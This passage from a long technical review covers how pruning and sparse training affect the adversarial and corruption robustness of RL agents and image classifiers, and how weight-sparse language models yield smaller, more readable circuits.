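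The performance term could be useful on its own for deciding how much to prune. *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies* (2025) derives limits on how far pruning can shift a controller's actions, so that engineers can calculate before deployment how much pruning a given error tolerance allows.

### Attacks on pruned robots

Pedley and colleagues trained PPO agents on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah for 50 million steps, with five seeds. The actor and critic each had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The researchers compared unpruned agents with agents pruned by four rules: random, magnitude, saliency (a gradient-based score like SNIP's), and a version of magnitude pruning that lets gradients pass through the mask. Pruning began a quarter of the way through training and followed the cubic schedule of gradual magnitude pruning.

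None of the rules grows new connections, so the experiments tested dense-to-sparse training, not methods like SET or RigL. The theorem doesn't cover regrowth either. A new connection that starts at zero leaves L unchanged at first, but can raise L once training changes the connection's weight.

The dense agents were already trained to resist attacks, using a penalty on the largest change in action probabilities that a false observation could cause. This makes them a stronger baseline than ordinary PPO agents.

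The researchers then used four attacks:

- The random attack picks any false observation within the budget.
- The value-guided attack looks for observations to which the critic assigns a low value.
- The MAD attack looks for observations that change the action probabilities as much as possible.
- The Robust Sarsa attack trains its own estimate of action values and looks for observations that lead the agent to choose bad actions.

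Pedley and colleagues report that pruning raised returns under attack to 1.1 to 1.6 times those of the dense agents. They place the best sparsity at about 30–50% for Hopper and Walker2d and 50–70% for HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah agents kept their normal performance up to about 70% sparsity, while the robustness of Walker2d agents collapsed beyond 50%.

On Hopper, pruning helped most against MAD and Robust Sarsa, adding several hundred points of return at 40–60% sparsity. The gains were smaller and less consistent against the value-guided attack. Pedley and colleagues plausibly suggest that pruning reduces the network's overall sensitivity but leaves specific weaknesses that a targeted attack can exploit. The guarantee covers all four attacks equally, so the uneven gains again show how little it determines in practice.

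Pruning also helped Hopper agents trained without the penalty on changed actions. Adding the penalty to pruned agents' training brought only modest further gains, mainly against the random and Robust Sarsa attacks, so the benefits of pruning and the penalty are not additive.

The detailed results are more mixed than the summary. The table gives the best sparsity for each rule, followed by the average return under attack at that sparsity, with the dense agent's return set to 1.

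| Pruning rule | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 30%: 1.26 | 70%: 1.24 | 90%: 1.23 |
| Magnitude, gradients pass the mask | 90%: 1.22 | 70%: 0.90 | 50%: 1.28 |
| Saliency | 85%: 1.28 | 30%: 1.13 | 85%: 1.26 |
| Random | 90%: 1.33 | 30%: 1.37 | 85%: 1.35 |

Only four of the twelve best sparsities fall within the reported ranges. Magnitude pruning, which Pedley and colleagues describe as the most consistent rule, did best at 30%, 70% and 90% on the three robots. Random pruning, which they call the least reliable, had the highest average return under attack on all three. This fits the calculation above, in which random pruning lowers L′ fastest, but a few lucky runs could also explain it.

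Choosing the "best sparsity" introduces bias. The researchers looked at the results for all levels, then picked the one with the highest combined score for normal and attacked performance. With only five seeds and an algorithm as variable as PPO, the highest of many noisy scores will usually overestimate the true performance at that level.

Pedley and colleagues also report the worst seed's score for each rule and robot, averaged over the attacks, and argue that these scores rule out lucky seeds as the source of the gains. But seven of the twelve scores are below the dense baseline. On Walker2d, magnitude pruning scores 0.53 and the version that lets gradients through scores 0.22. Some shortfall would be normal if the baseline is an average over seeds, because the worst of five runs is usually below average. Even so, these scores don't show that the gains are reliable.

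### Why small, spaced steps worked best

Pedley and colleagues use the term micro-pruning for removing weights in many small steps instead of a few large ones. They justify it with the sensitivity S in the regret formula. A large step can move the weights through regions where the output reacts strongly to small changes, which makes S high. After a small step, the network is still close to where it was, and training can repair the damage before the next step.

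Pruning after every training step made the results more erratic, even though this argument favours the smallest possible steps. Hopper agents did best with a mask update every 20 steps, and agents for the other two robots did best with one every 10 to 15. Pedley and colleagues blame noise in the gradients. A single noisy update can briefly push a useful weight below the pruning threshold, and waiting a few steps gives it time to recover. The best interval is therefore a compromise between making small changes and choosing reliably which weights to prune, and the theorem doesn't specify it.

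### What pruning does for certified image classifiers

Certification is more practical for small image classifiers, where a program called a verifier tries to prove that no change within the budget can alter the predicted class. *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why pruning can help the verifier.

First, pruning narrows the range of values the verifier has to consider. If each input to a neuron can be off by up to r, the simplest method calculates that the neuron's sum can be off by up to r times the total of its absolute weights. With weights of 0.5, −0.1 and 0.4 and r = 0.1, the sum can be off by up to 0.1. Pruning the −0.1 weight reduces this to 0.09.

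Second, pruning can reduce the number of unstable neurons, whose summed input might be either positive or negative within the budget. A common type of neuron outputs zero when this sum is negative, so the verifier may have to treat the two cases separately. Ten unstable neurons can lead to 1,024 combinations of cases, and twenty to more than a million. A verifier with a time limit may stop before it has checked them all.

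Both effects make a network easier to verify, but not necessarily more robust. For example, if x lies between 0.9 and 1.1 in the network with two cancelling paths, the simple method calculates an output range of −0.2 to 0.2 because it doesn't account for the paths cancelling. Deleting one path reduces the width of the calculated range from 0.4 to 0.2, but increases the width of the actual range from zero to 0.2.

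Li and colleagues trained a seven-layer network on three image collections. They pruned it in up to 16 rounds, as in Frankle and Carbin's search for winning tickets, rather than within a single training run. Adversarial training trains the network on attacked images, while certified training directly minimizes a worst-case error that the program can calculate. The table shows results for magnitude pruning on CIFAR-10, where each colour value in an image could change by up to 2 on a scale of 255. The last column gives the share of images for which the verifier proved that the network's correct answer could not change.

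| Training | Weights left | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 100% | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% |
| Adversarial | 3% | 62.2% | 55.4% | 23.5% |
| Certified | 100% | 54.1% | – | 43.0% |
| Certified | 13% | 61.0% | – | 50.1% |

With adversarial training, pruning raised the proved accuracy from 1.5% to 23.5% but lowered the accuracy under attack from 68.6% to 55.4%. A network's true robust accuracy lies between its proved accuracy and its accuracy under attack, so the dense network might still be the more robust of the two. Pruning also cut the average verification time from 279 to 135 seconds per image. The limit was 300 seconds, so the dense network's proved accuracy may be so low largely because the verifier ran out of time.

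The results for certified training are more encouraging. Both normal and proved accuracy improved on average over five seeds, and a further penalty on unstable neurons raised proved accuracy to 51.2%. Here pruning seems to have helped the network learn under a very demanding training goal.

Le and Cao (2026), in *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks*, retrained their pruned classifiers to the same accuracy as the dense ones, which makes the comparison fairer. They used ten seeds and tried to certify 100 images per network. The table shows how many they certified at one attack budget for each of two datasets, handwritten digits and photographs of frost on Mars.

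| Share of weights pruned | Digits | Mars frost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54.3 ± 28.9 | 77.3 ± 6.0 |
| 40% | 59.7 ± 27.1 | 79.8 ± 3.6 |
| 70% | 33.6 ± 26.7 | 82.1 ± 2.1 |
| 80% | 16.6 ± 14.3 | 81.4 ± 4.2 |

Heavy pruning improved the frost classifiers slightly but severely reduced the number of digits that the verifier could certify. The gain for digits at 40% is small compared with the variation between seeds. At the two largest budgets for the frost images, the dense networks did at least as well as any pruned ones. Certified robustness can therefore get worse when a network is pruned and retrained, a case that Pedley and colleagues' theorem does not settle.

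Pruning can also help certify the original network. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) proves that a guarantee for a pruned network carries over to the original if the two networks' outputs stay close for every input within the attack budget. Suppose the correct class leads by at least 0.5 in the pruned network, and no output differs between the networks by more than 0.1. The lead in the original can then be at most 0.2 smaller, so it is at least 0.3 and the prediction is safe. It is difficult to prove that the outputs stay that close.

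### Sparsity can concentrate sensitivity

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for networks trained to suit structured pruning. Such training concentrates a layer's weight in a few neurons or directions, so the rest can be removed with little loss. An attacker can then target the directions that remain strong.

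Two small matrices show the effect. One has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other has the rows (1.41, 0) and (0, 0). Both have a Frobenius norm of about 1.41. The second matrix is sparser but more sensitive in its worst direction, because it multiplies a change in the first input by 1.41, while the first matrix leaves the size of any change the same.

Barsbey and colleagues tested this with several kinds of image network. As they made the networks' structure more compressible, accuracy under attack fell, even when training included attacked images. In the experiments on fully connected networks, they held the Frobenius norm constant so that the overall size of the weights could not explain the result. These more compressible networks were also more vulnerable to universal attacks, in which the same small change fools a network on many images.

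This does not contradict Pedley and colleagues' theorem. Deleting a weight lowers the norms if the other weights stay the same, but training a network to work with fewer neurons can make the remaining weights larger. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025) describes a related risk at high sparsity. Pruning shrinks the weights' overall norm, but it can sharply widen the gap between the most and the least that a layer stretches its inputs, which can make the network fragile again.

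In *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026), image classifiers with 80% unstructured sparsity outperformed dense ones at nearly every strength of attack. But the sparse networks were also trained by a different method, designed to help them cope with unfamiliar kinds of image, so sparsity may not explain all of the difference. Pedley and colleagues' agents also had unstructured sparsity, so their experiments don't show whether removing whole neurons, which saves more time on ordinary hardware, would make an agent easier to attack.

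## Stress tests with noise, image corruption and damaged connections

Pedley and colleagues used attacks designed to find the most harmful false readings. Everyday faults, such as a grainy or foggy camera image or a failing memory chip that changes some of the stored weights, aren't targeted at a network's weak points. To study these faults, researchers train a network normally and then add noise, corrupt its images or damage its connections.

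### Noisy pixels in Atari games

Sparsity can make an agent more or less sensitive to noise, so its overall effect is hard to predict. Suppose a neuron averages 64 neighbouring pixels of similar brightness, each with independent noise of standard deviation 30. Averaging reduces the noise to 30/√64 = 3.75. If the neuron averages only 16 of these pixels, the noise doubles to 30/√16 = 7.5. But a sparse network may also have fewer connections to pixels that don't matter in the game, so noise in those pixels does less damage.

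Graesser and colleagues took DQN agents that had learned from ordinary Atari images and added separate Gaussian noise to every pixel they saw. The noise had a standard deviation of up to 30, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. They compared dense networks with networks trained by SET and RigL, at 100%, 50% and 10% of the standard number of weights. They tried to pick agents with similar scores, so that no method began with a large lead.

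Weak noise made little difference. Under strong noise, small networks generally did better than large ones, and sparse networks did better on average than dense ones. The clearest result was for the smallest networks, those with 10% of the weights, where RigL agents withstood strong noise better than dense agents of the same size in every game tested. With 50% of the weights, the dense agent was the most robust on Q*bert, while the sparse agents did better on Pong and Ms. Pac-Man. SET agents were usually less robust than RigL agents, although the two score similarly without noise at most sparsities.

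Graesser and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. Picking agents with similar scores may have affected the result, because sparse agents usually outscore dense agents of the same size. The dense agents picked may therefore have come from unusually good runs, or the sparse ones from unusually poor runs. Independent pixel noise is also only one kind of disturbance, and dirt on a lens, for example, would hide the same part of every image.

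### What heavily pruned classifiers forget

Evidence from image classifiers is more extensive and less favourable. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each sparsity level using Zhu and Gupta's gradual magnitude pruning. The table shows results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

| Sparsity | Accuracy | Classes affected | Images affected |
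|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

A class counts as affected if its accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy. For example, accuracy on fiddler crabs might fall by 15 points while overall accuracy falls by 4. Some classes gained relative to overall accuracy, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain.

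An image counts as affected if the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differs from the most common answer among the 30 dense ones. At 90% sparsity, about a tenth of the test images were affected, although overall accuracy fell by only 4 points.

With a 5% significance threshold, about 50 of 1,000 classes would appear affected by chance even if pruning did nothing, so the 68 classes at 30% sparsity are weak evidence that pruning has an effect. The 637 classes at 90% sparsity are far more than would be expected by chance.

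Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers, who didn't know which images were affected, to describe 1,230 images to find out what the affected ones have in common. The affected images more often had a wrong or inadequate label (20% against 9%), showed several objects (59% against 40%) or required a choice between very similar classes (44% against 9%). The dense networks also did poorly on these images, with an accuracy of 40% on those affected at 90% sparsity. This follows partly from the definition of an affected image, since the most common answer changes most easily when the dense networks already disagree.

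Hooker and colleagues conclude that a network uses much of its spare capacity for rare and unusual examples. The pruned network may have lost little of value on some of these images, because the official label was wrong or only one of several reasonable answers.

The results for corrupted images are easier to interpret. Hooker and colleagues took networks trained on clean images and tested them on ImageNet-C, a version of the test set with artificial blur, noise, fog and other defects.

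| Test images | Dense | 70% sparse | 90% sparse | Relative loss at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.7% | 75.0% | 72.6% | 5% |
| Changed brightness | 69.5% | 67.5% | 64.1% | 8% |
| Fog | 56.2% | 54.5% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Gaussian noise | 45.4% | 42.0% | 32.9% | 28% |
| Impulse noise | 42.2% | 37.9% | 25.3% | 40% |

Impulse noise sets random pixels to extreme values. (The paper's text gives the 40% figure for shot noise, but its detailed results list it for impulse noise.) At 90% sparsity, the loss was larger for every type of corruption than for clean images, and by far the largest for noise. At 70%, the losses were much smaller.

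Storing each weight less precisely did less harm than removing weights. Reducing the weights from 32 to 8 bits, which shrinks a network to a quarter of its original size, affected 119 or 144 classes, depending on the method. Pruning 70% of the weights, which leaves at least 30% of the original size, affected 372 classes.

In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem in networks pruned after training and then retrained. They measured a network's "prune potential", the largest share of weights they could remove without losing performance on a given test. Prune potential varied greatly between tests, and even small changes to the images could lower it. They advise against pruning at all if a network may receive unexpected kinds of data. Retraining on altered images recovered some of the lost robustness, but this works best for alterations that the designers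 can foresee.

### Small gains at low sparsity

Dynamic sparse training seems to have the opposite effect when it removes only a modest share of the weights. *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on corrupted images and videos. Besides SET and RigL, it tested MEST, which starts with slightly more weights than its target, and GraNet, which starts denser still and removes more connections than it grows until it reaches the target. The table gives the dense network's accuracy on corrupted data and the gains of RigL, MEST and GraNet over it in percentage points. All three chose new connections by gradient in these tests.

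| Corrupted data | Network | Sparsity | Dense | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 40% | 73.3% | 0 to 0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet34 | 40% | 51.7% | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| TinyImageNet | EfficientNet-B0 | 40% | 15.4% | 0.4 to 1.1 |
| ImageNet, common defects | ResNet50 | 10% | 38.4% | 0.3 |
| ImageNet, other defects | ResNet50 | 10% | 40.4% | 0.1 to 1.1 |
| ImageNet, realistic 3D effects | ResNet50 | 10% | 43.6% | 0.3 to 0.8 |
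| ImageNet, common defects | DeiT (transformer) | 10% | 54.7% | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Videos of human actions | 3D ResNet50 | 10% | 51.1% | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| Videos of human actions | I3D | 10% | 53.6% | 1.4 to 2.7 |

No sparse method did worse than dense training, although GraNet only tied with it on CIFAR-10. Two thirds of the gains are below one percentage point. Wu and colleagues ran three seeds on the three smaller image datasets, but these summary results don't show how much the runs varied, and they cover only one sparsity level per test. On CIFAR-10 the advantage appeared only at certain levels, including the 40% in the table, while on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet it generally held from 30% to 70%.

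When networks labelled every pixel of corrupted photographs, two SET networks got 77.3% and 77.4% of pixels right, compared with 76.8% for the dense network. On clean photographs, all three scored between 85.6% and 85.7%, so better performance there cannot explain the small gain. This makes it less likely that SET networks score higher on corrupted images simply because they are better at classifying images in general.

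The largest gains were for noise. At the strongest level of impulse or Gaussian noise on ImageNet, MEST's accuracy was nearly 25% higher than the dense network's in relative terms. A rise from 8% to 10%, for example, would be a 25% relative gain.

Wu and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of frequencies. Any image is a sum of patterns that change at different rates across it. A bright sky above a dark field is mostly low-frequency, while the texture of fur and much of the noise in a grainy photograph are high-frequency. When the researchers removed only the high frequencies from clean test images, which blurs them, the sparse networks' accuracy suffered less than the dense networks'. Removing only the low frequencies hurt both about equally. The sparse networks therefore seem to rely less on fine detail, and noise in that detail affects them less.

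Wu and colleagues also found that many of the zero weights clustered around particular input and output channels, as if training had cut back whole features. The dense networks had similar clusters of small weights, but these didn't reach zero. Wu and colleagues suggest that the limit on connections makes a network concentrate on its most useful features.

The frequency test describes how these networks differ, but it doesn't show that sparsity always reduces reliance on fine detail. In Hooker and colleagues' 90% sparse networks, noise caused the greatest losses instead of the greatest gains. Very sparse networks may have too few connections to average out the noise, as in the example with 16 pixels instead of 64.

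### Why the results differ

Sparsity level explains much of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues removed 10% of the weights in their ImageNet tests, while Hooker and colleagues found the worst damage at 90%. GraNet supports this explanation. Like gradual pruning, it removes more weights than it grows, yet it did no harm at low sparsity.

High sparsity doesn't always make a classifier fragile. *A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2021) compared six methods on CIFAR-10 at sparsities from 50% to 95%, using five kinds of network and training five copies for each setting.

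| Method | Procedure | Accuracy on corrupted images, compared with dense |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train, prune once, train a little more | Lower, especially at high sparsity |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | Prune throughout training | Lower, especially at high sparsity |
| Weight rewinding | Train, prune, return to early weights, repeat | Moderately higher |
| Learning-rate rewinding | Train, prune, restart the learning-rate schedule, repeat | Moderately higher |
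| Edge-popup | Leave the random starting weights untrained and learn only the mask | Much higher |
| Biprop | As edge-popup, but with only two possible weight values | Much higher |

Edge-popup and biprop rely on a stronger form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, in which a large random network already contains a good subnetwork. They sometimes had slightly lower accuracy on clean images. At high sparsity, they gained more when the starting network was larger.

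Diffenderfer and colleagues also added noise of one frequency at a time to the images. In one network at 80% sparsity, the two mask-only methods lowered the error rate at nearly all frequencies, by up to 50 percentage points. Fine-tuning and gradual pruning raised it by 10 points in some cases. Diffenderfer and colleagues say it is unclear why only some methods help.

These gains are weak evidence about the methods researchers use for agents. Gradual magnitude pruning was the only one of the six methods compared that removed weights while training the rest in a single run, and it made the classifiers less robust. The comparison did not include SET or RigL.

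Results can also conflict because studies use different measures. Suppose a test has 900 common images and 100 rare ones. A dense network gets 80% of the common images and 50% of the rare ones right, for a total of 770 correct answers. A sparse network gets 82% and 36% right, for a total of 774. Average accuracy rises from 77.0% to 77.4%, although accuracy on the rare images falls by 14 points. Wu and colleagues report average accuracy, so their results don't rule out losses like those that Hooker and colleagues found. An agent's average return could similarly rise if it got slightly better at ordinary walking but worse at recovering from a rare fall.

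### Damaged connections

Changes to stored weights can make a network faulty even when its input is correct. Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, studied such damage in multilayer perceptrons trained to classify small images of digits, clothing, Japanese characters or letters. Each network had three sparse hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each and a dense output layer. The sparse layers kept 1% of their possible connections, about 27,840 out of 2.78 million.

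The program rewired the sparse layers after each pass through the training data. One group of networks grew new connections at random, as SET does. The other used link prediction, which adds connections where the existing pattern makes them most likely, just as two people with many mutual friends probably know each other. Both groups reached nearly the same final accuracy. Link prediction got there in fewer passes, but each update took about twice as long.

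Sulyok and colleagues then damaged the trained networks without retraining them.

| Damage | Effect on accuracy | More robust networks |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the largest weights first | Collapses after at most 10% of connections | Link prediction on two datasets, random growth on two |
| Remove random connections | Falls steadily, reaching its minimum at about 80% | Link prediction slightly on three datasets, no difference on one |
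| Remove the smallest weights first | Falls little until about 80% | Random growth on all four |
| Swap weights of similar size | Falls quickly | Mixed |
| Add noise to all weights | Falls quickly | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because Sulyok and colleagues credit link prediction with better noise resistance in their results section, but credit random growth in their discussion. They mention adversarial attacks in the abstract but report no test that changes the input images.

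They explain some of the differences by the sizes of the weights. Random growth left more medium to fairly large weights. More of these useful weights remain when the smallest are removed first, whereas removing connections at random is more likely to hit one of them.

Removing the smallest weights is ordinary magnitude pruning, so good results there mean the networks could have been even sparser. Removing weights at random is closer to a hardware fault, and accuracy began to fall straight away. Sulyok and colleagues didn't include a dense network, so their experiment compares two ways of growing connections and can't show whether sparse networks tolerate damage better than dense ones.

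Timpl, Entezari and colleagues (2021) compared sparse and dense networks in *Understanding the effect of sparsity on neural networks robustness*. They used fixed random masks and kept the number of weights constant by making the networks wider as they made them sparser.

After training, the researchers added noise to each weight in proportion to its size. At a noise level of 0.25, a weight of 0.8 typically shifts by 0.2. Accuracy under this noise first rose as the networks became wider and sparser, and fell only at extreme sparsity, where too few connections were left between the layers. Accuracy on corrupted images followed the same pattern.

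### Fewer weights, regularization or rewiring?

Either having fewer weights or rewiring them could explain a gain in robustness. Limiting connections may also act as regularization, which is any restriction that keeps a network from fitting accidental details of its training data.

Timpl and colleagues' experiment separates the effect of sparsity from that of the number of weights. Since robustness didn't fall until sparsity was extreme, they attribute the drops in earlier pruning studies to having fewer weights rather than to sparsity itself. To check Hooker and colleagues' findings, they also recorded accuracy on the worst class, which did not fall as the networks became wider and sparser. But their networks were much smaller than the ImageNet classifiers and distinguished at most 100 classes.

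The gain in robustness may also come from width. *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* (2020) reports that widening a network without adding weights improves accuracy, up to a point. In Graesser and colleagues' noise test, too, the small RigL agents may have coped better with noise because they had more neurons than dense agents with the same number of weights.

Regularization is harder to isolate, and researchers have used it to explain opposite results. Wu and colleagues think sparsity adds regularization and so makes networks more robust. Liebenwein and colleagues suspect that large networks have built-in regularization, and that pruned networks are fragile because they lose some of it.

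Wu and colleagues tested whether the sparse network keeps its lead when the dense network gets another form of regularization. Their test on CIFAR-100 used Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels.

| Training | Dense | SET | SET's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Mixup | 51.7% | 52.6% | 0.9 points |
| With Mixup | 54.8% | 54.9% | 0.2 points |

They describe SET and Mixup as complementary. But Mixup alone helped the dense network more than three times as much as SET did, and most of SET's advantage disappeared when both networks used Mixup. This suggests that the two techniques provide largely the same benefit, though the evidence is a single comparison with small differences.

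Another approach is to run a pruning procedure without removing any weights. *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (2022) does this to separate the benefit of the additional training from that of having fewer weights. When some training images had wrong labels, the regularization from removing weights was important for good accuracy. This is evidence for a regularizing effect, but wrong labels during training are a different disturbance from corrupted images after training.

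A network can become more robust without being rewired during training. Timpl and colleagues found a gain with fixed masks, and Ayle, Rachwan and colleagues (2022) report that an already trained network contains sparse subnetworks that are more robust without any further training. Rewiring might still increase robustness further, but whether an experiment can detect this depends on which networks it compares.

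| Networks compared | Differences between them |
|---|---|
| Rewired sparse and full dense | Number of weights, limit on connections, rewiring |
| Rewired sparse and narrow dense, equal weights | Width, pattern of connections, rewiring |
| Fixed-mask sparse and narrow dense, equal weights | Width, pattern of connections |
| Rewired sparse and fixed-mask sparse, equal width and sparsity | Rewiring |

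Only the last comparison, with fixed-mask networks, isolates the effect of rewiring. Grooten and colleagues made this comparison for agents with irrelevant inputs and found that rewiring clearly helped on Humanoid, because it moved connections to the real sensors. That advantage may not carry over to noise that appears only after training, when the connections can no longer change. Wu and colleagues had no fixed-mask networks, and all of Sulyok and colleagues' networks changed their connections. Graesser and colleagues left fixed-mask agents out of their noise test, although they had already trained some for their main benchmark.

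## Language models trained with few weights: are their circuits easier to read?

Pruning leaves a network with fewer connections to trace, but its neurons may be as hard to understand as before. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier. They considered whether pruning would make the network easier to understand by clearing away clutter, make concepts harder to find by squeezing them into fewer weights, or make no difference until the network lost accuracy.

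### Counting readable units in a pruned image network

Frankle and Bau used a technique called network dissection, which looks for units that respond to recognizable concepts. A unit is one output channel of a convolutional layer. The technique uses images with pixel-level labels for colours, textures, objects and scenes. It marks the pixels where a unit's activity is in its top 0.5%, then compares them with the pixels that have a given label:

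overlap = pixels in both sets / pixels in either set

A unit counts as interpretable if its overlap with some concept is above 0.05. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, the label "dog" covers 3,000, and 400 pixels are in both sets. The two sets cover 3,600 distinct pixels, so the overlap is 400 / 3,600 = 0.11 and the unit counts as a dog detector. The threshold is low, but it is the same for dense and pruned networks.

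The researchers pruned the network with a version of the lottery ticket search, removing 20% of the remaining weights in each round. In all three runs, the number of interpretable units among the 2,048 they examined stayed about the same until 16.8% of the weights were left. With further pruning, it fell along with accuracy. Concepts such as objects and scenes were the most likely to disappear.

With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable. About 70% of those, or roughly 55% of the originally interpretable units, still responded to the same concept.

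Pruning neither helped nor harmed interpretability by this measure. Frankle and Bau note that removing whole units, or retraining for less time, might give a different result. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of interpretability research, cites their experiment as evidence that sparsity can simplify the relationships between neurons without making individual neurons easier to interpret.

The pruned networks were also still complex. In a typical late layer of ResNet-50, each unit has 4,608 incoming weights (3 × 3 × 512). If pruning leaves 16.8% of them, the unit combines about 770 inputs.

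### Keeping one weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, went much further, training language models that kept as few as one weight in 1,000. They reasoned that a neuron with very few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other neurons, so training should favour simpler circuits.

The lead author's post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* gives another reason. If features share neurons, a model can have interference weights, which are useless side effects of the sharing. Forcing most weights to zero is a straightforward way to remove them, but training then takes a lot of compute.

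The models use the transformer design of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, and learn to predict Python code. Training works as follows:

1. The program takes an ordinary training step with AdamW, a variant of Adam. It calculates gradients for all weights, including those at zero.
2. In each weight matrix, it keeps a fixed number of the largest weights by absolute value and sets the rest to zero.
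3. It repeats this at every step, gradually lowering the number of weights it keeps. The limit starts at the full matrix and usually reaches its target halfway through training.

Suppose a matrix has six weights, of which only three may be nonzero. Those three are currently 0.80, −0.50 and 0.04. A training step changes 0.04 to 0.03 and one of the zeros to −0.05. The program then keeps 0.80, −0.50 and −0.05, and sets 0.03 to zero.

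The mask can therefore change at every step, even after the limit has stopped falling. This makes the method a form of dense-to-sparse training in which connections can return. But it is hard for them to return, because a weight at zero has to grow larger than the smallest surviving weight in a single step. Top-KAST makes this easier by storing the values of inactive weights instead of erasing them.

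Gao and colleagues also keep Adam's running averages for every weight, including pruned ones. When a pruned weight returns, its averages therefore cover its full history, which should prevent the oversized first steps that Xiao and colleagues found in other language models.

Several other choices helped to stabilize training or keep the circuits simple:

- The learning rate rises as the number of nonzero weights falls, in proportion to one over its square root. Without this adjustment, starting dense and becoming sparse gradually gave no benefit.
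- Each neuron keeps at least four nonzero weights, to reduce the number of dead neurons.
- At most a quarter of the values at each point in the model can be nonzero for a given input, which adds mild activation sparsity.
- A dense table scores each possible next token using only the current one, so the sparse weights don't have to memorize common pairs.

Training on more text improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger.

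### More neurons, but no more weights

A narrow network with few weights has to use each neuron for several purposes. Gao and colleagues therefore made their models wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs, 4,000 neurons and 40,000 nonzero weights. It is 99% sparse, and each neuron has 10 inputs on average. If the width doubles to 2,000 inputs and 8,000 neurons but the number of nonzero weights stays the same, each neuron has five inputs on average and the layer is 99.75% sparse.

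The wider layer has more neurons to represent separate concepts and more possible ways to arrange its connections. If sparsity stayed at 99%, the number of nonzero weights would rise from 40,000 to 160,000, so an improvement could come from having more weights.

### Measuring the size of a circuit

To compare models, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. One tests whether it closes a string with the right kind of quote mark. Another tests whether it tracks whether a variable is a set or a string.

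For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the model that could do it. In a transformer, each token has a list of numbers called the residual stream, which passes from layer to layer. Each position in the list is a channel. Layers read from some channels and add their results to others. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers contain ordinary neurons and process each token separately.

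A node in a circuit is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The program gives each node i a trainable number τᵢ between −1 and 1, and keeps the node only if τᵢ is positive. It then minimizes

task loss + c · (number of nodes kept)

where c sets the price of a node. If c is 0.0001, a node is worth keeping only if it lowers the task loss by more than 0.0001. Keeping or dropping a node is an all-or-nothing choice with no useful gradient, so the program uses the gradient of a smooth curve in its place.

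Mean ablation fixes each dropped node at its average activation over the training data. If a neuron's output is usually close to 5, later layers may rely on that value. Mean ablation preserves it but removes any information carried by the output's variation between inputs.

In most tests, the circuit had to reach a task loss of 0.15, the loss of a model that always gives the right answer a probability of 86%. Gao and colleagues then counted the edges in each circuit and took the geometric mean over the tasks, so that one very large circuit wouldn't dominate the result.

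### Circuits one sixteenth the size

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted Python code equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at every task loss they tried.

Part of the difference arises because a sparse model has fewer edges to begin with. If 10 nodes feed into 10 others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model might have 15. Even so, fewer edges leave less to explain, and the two models predicted code equally well.

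The models still performed well with every node outside the circuits frozen, so the circuits were sufficient for the tasks. This is unsurprising, because the search selects circuits for sufficiency.

The test of necessity is more independent. Gao and colleagues froze only the circuit's nodes, at their mean activations, and left the rest of the model running. Performance collapsed. If the model had a second, separate way of doing the task, it should still have performed well. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness, and a replication, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, casts doubt on whether the circuits work the way the full model does.

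As expected, wider models with the same number of nonzero weights predicted code better and had smaller circuits. Removing more weights at a fixed width also made the circuits smaller, but it made the predictions worse.

### How the model closes a string

A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so Gao and colleagues also examined three by hand, spending about a day on each. Because they chose tasks whose circuits looked simple, these three are probably among the clearest examples.

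The simplest circuit selects the quote mark that closes a Python string, which must match the single or double quote that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

It relies on an attention head, a part of an attention layer that collects information from earlier tokens. The head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. The better they match, the more the head copies of that token's value. The circuit works in four steps:

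1. The opening quote activates certain residual channels, depending on its type.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both kinds of quote. The other is a type classifier, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. It finds the opening quote and copies its type to the last token.
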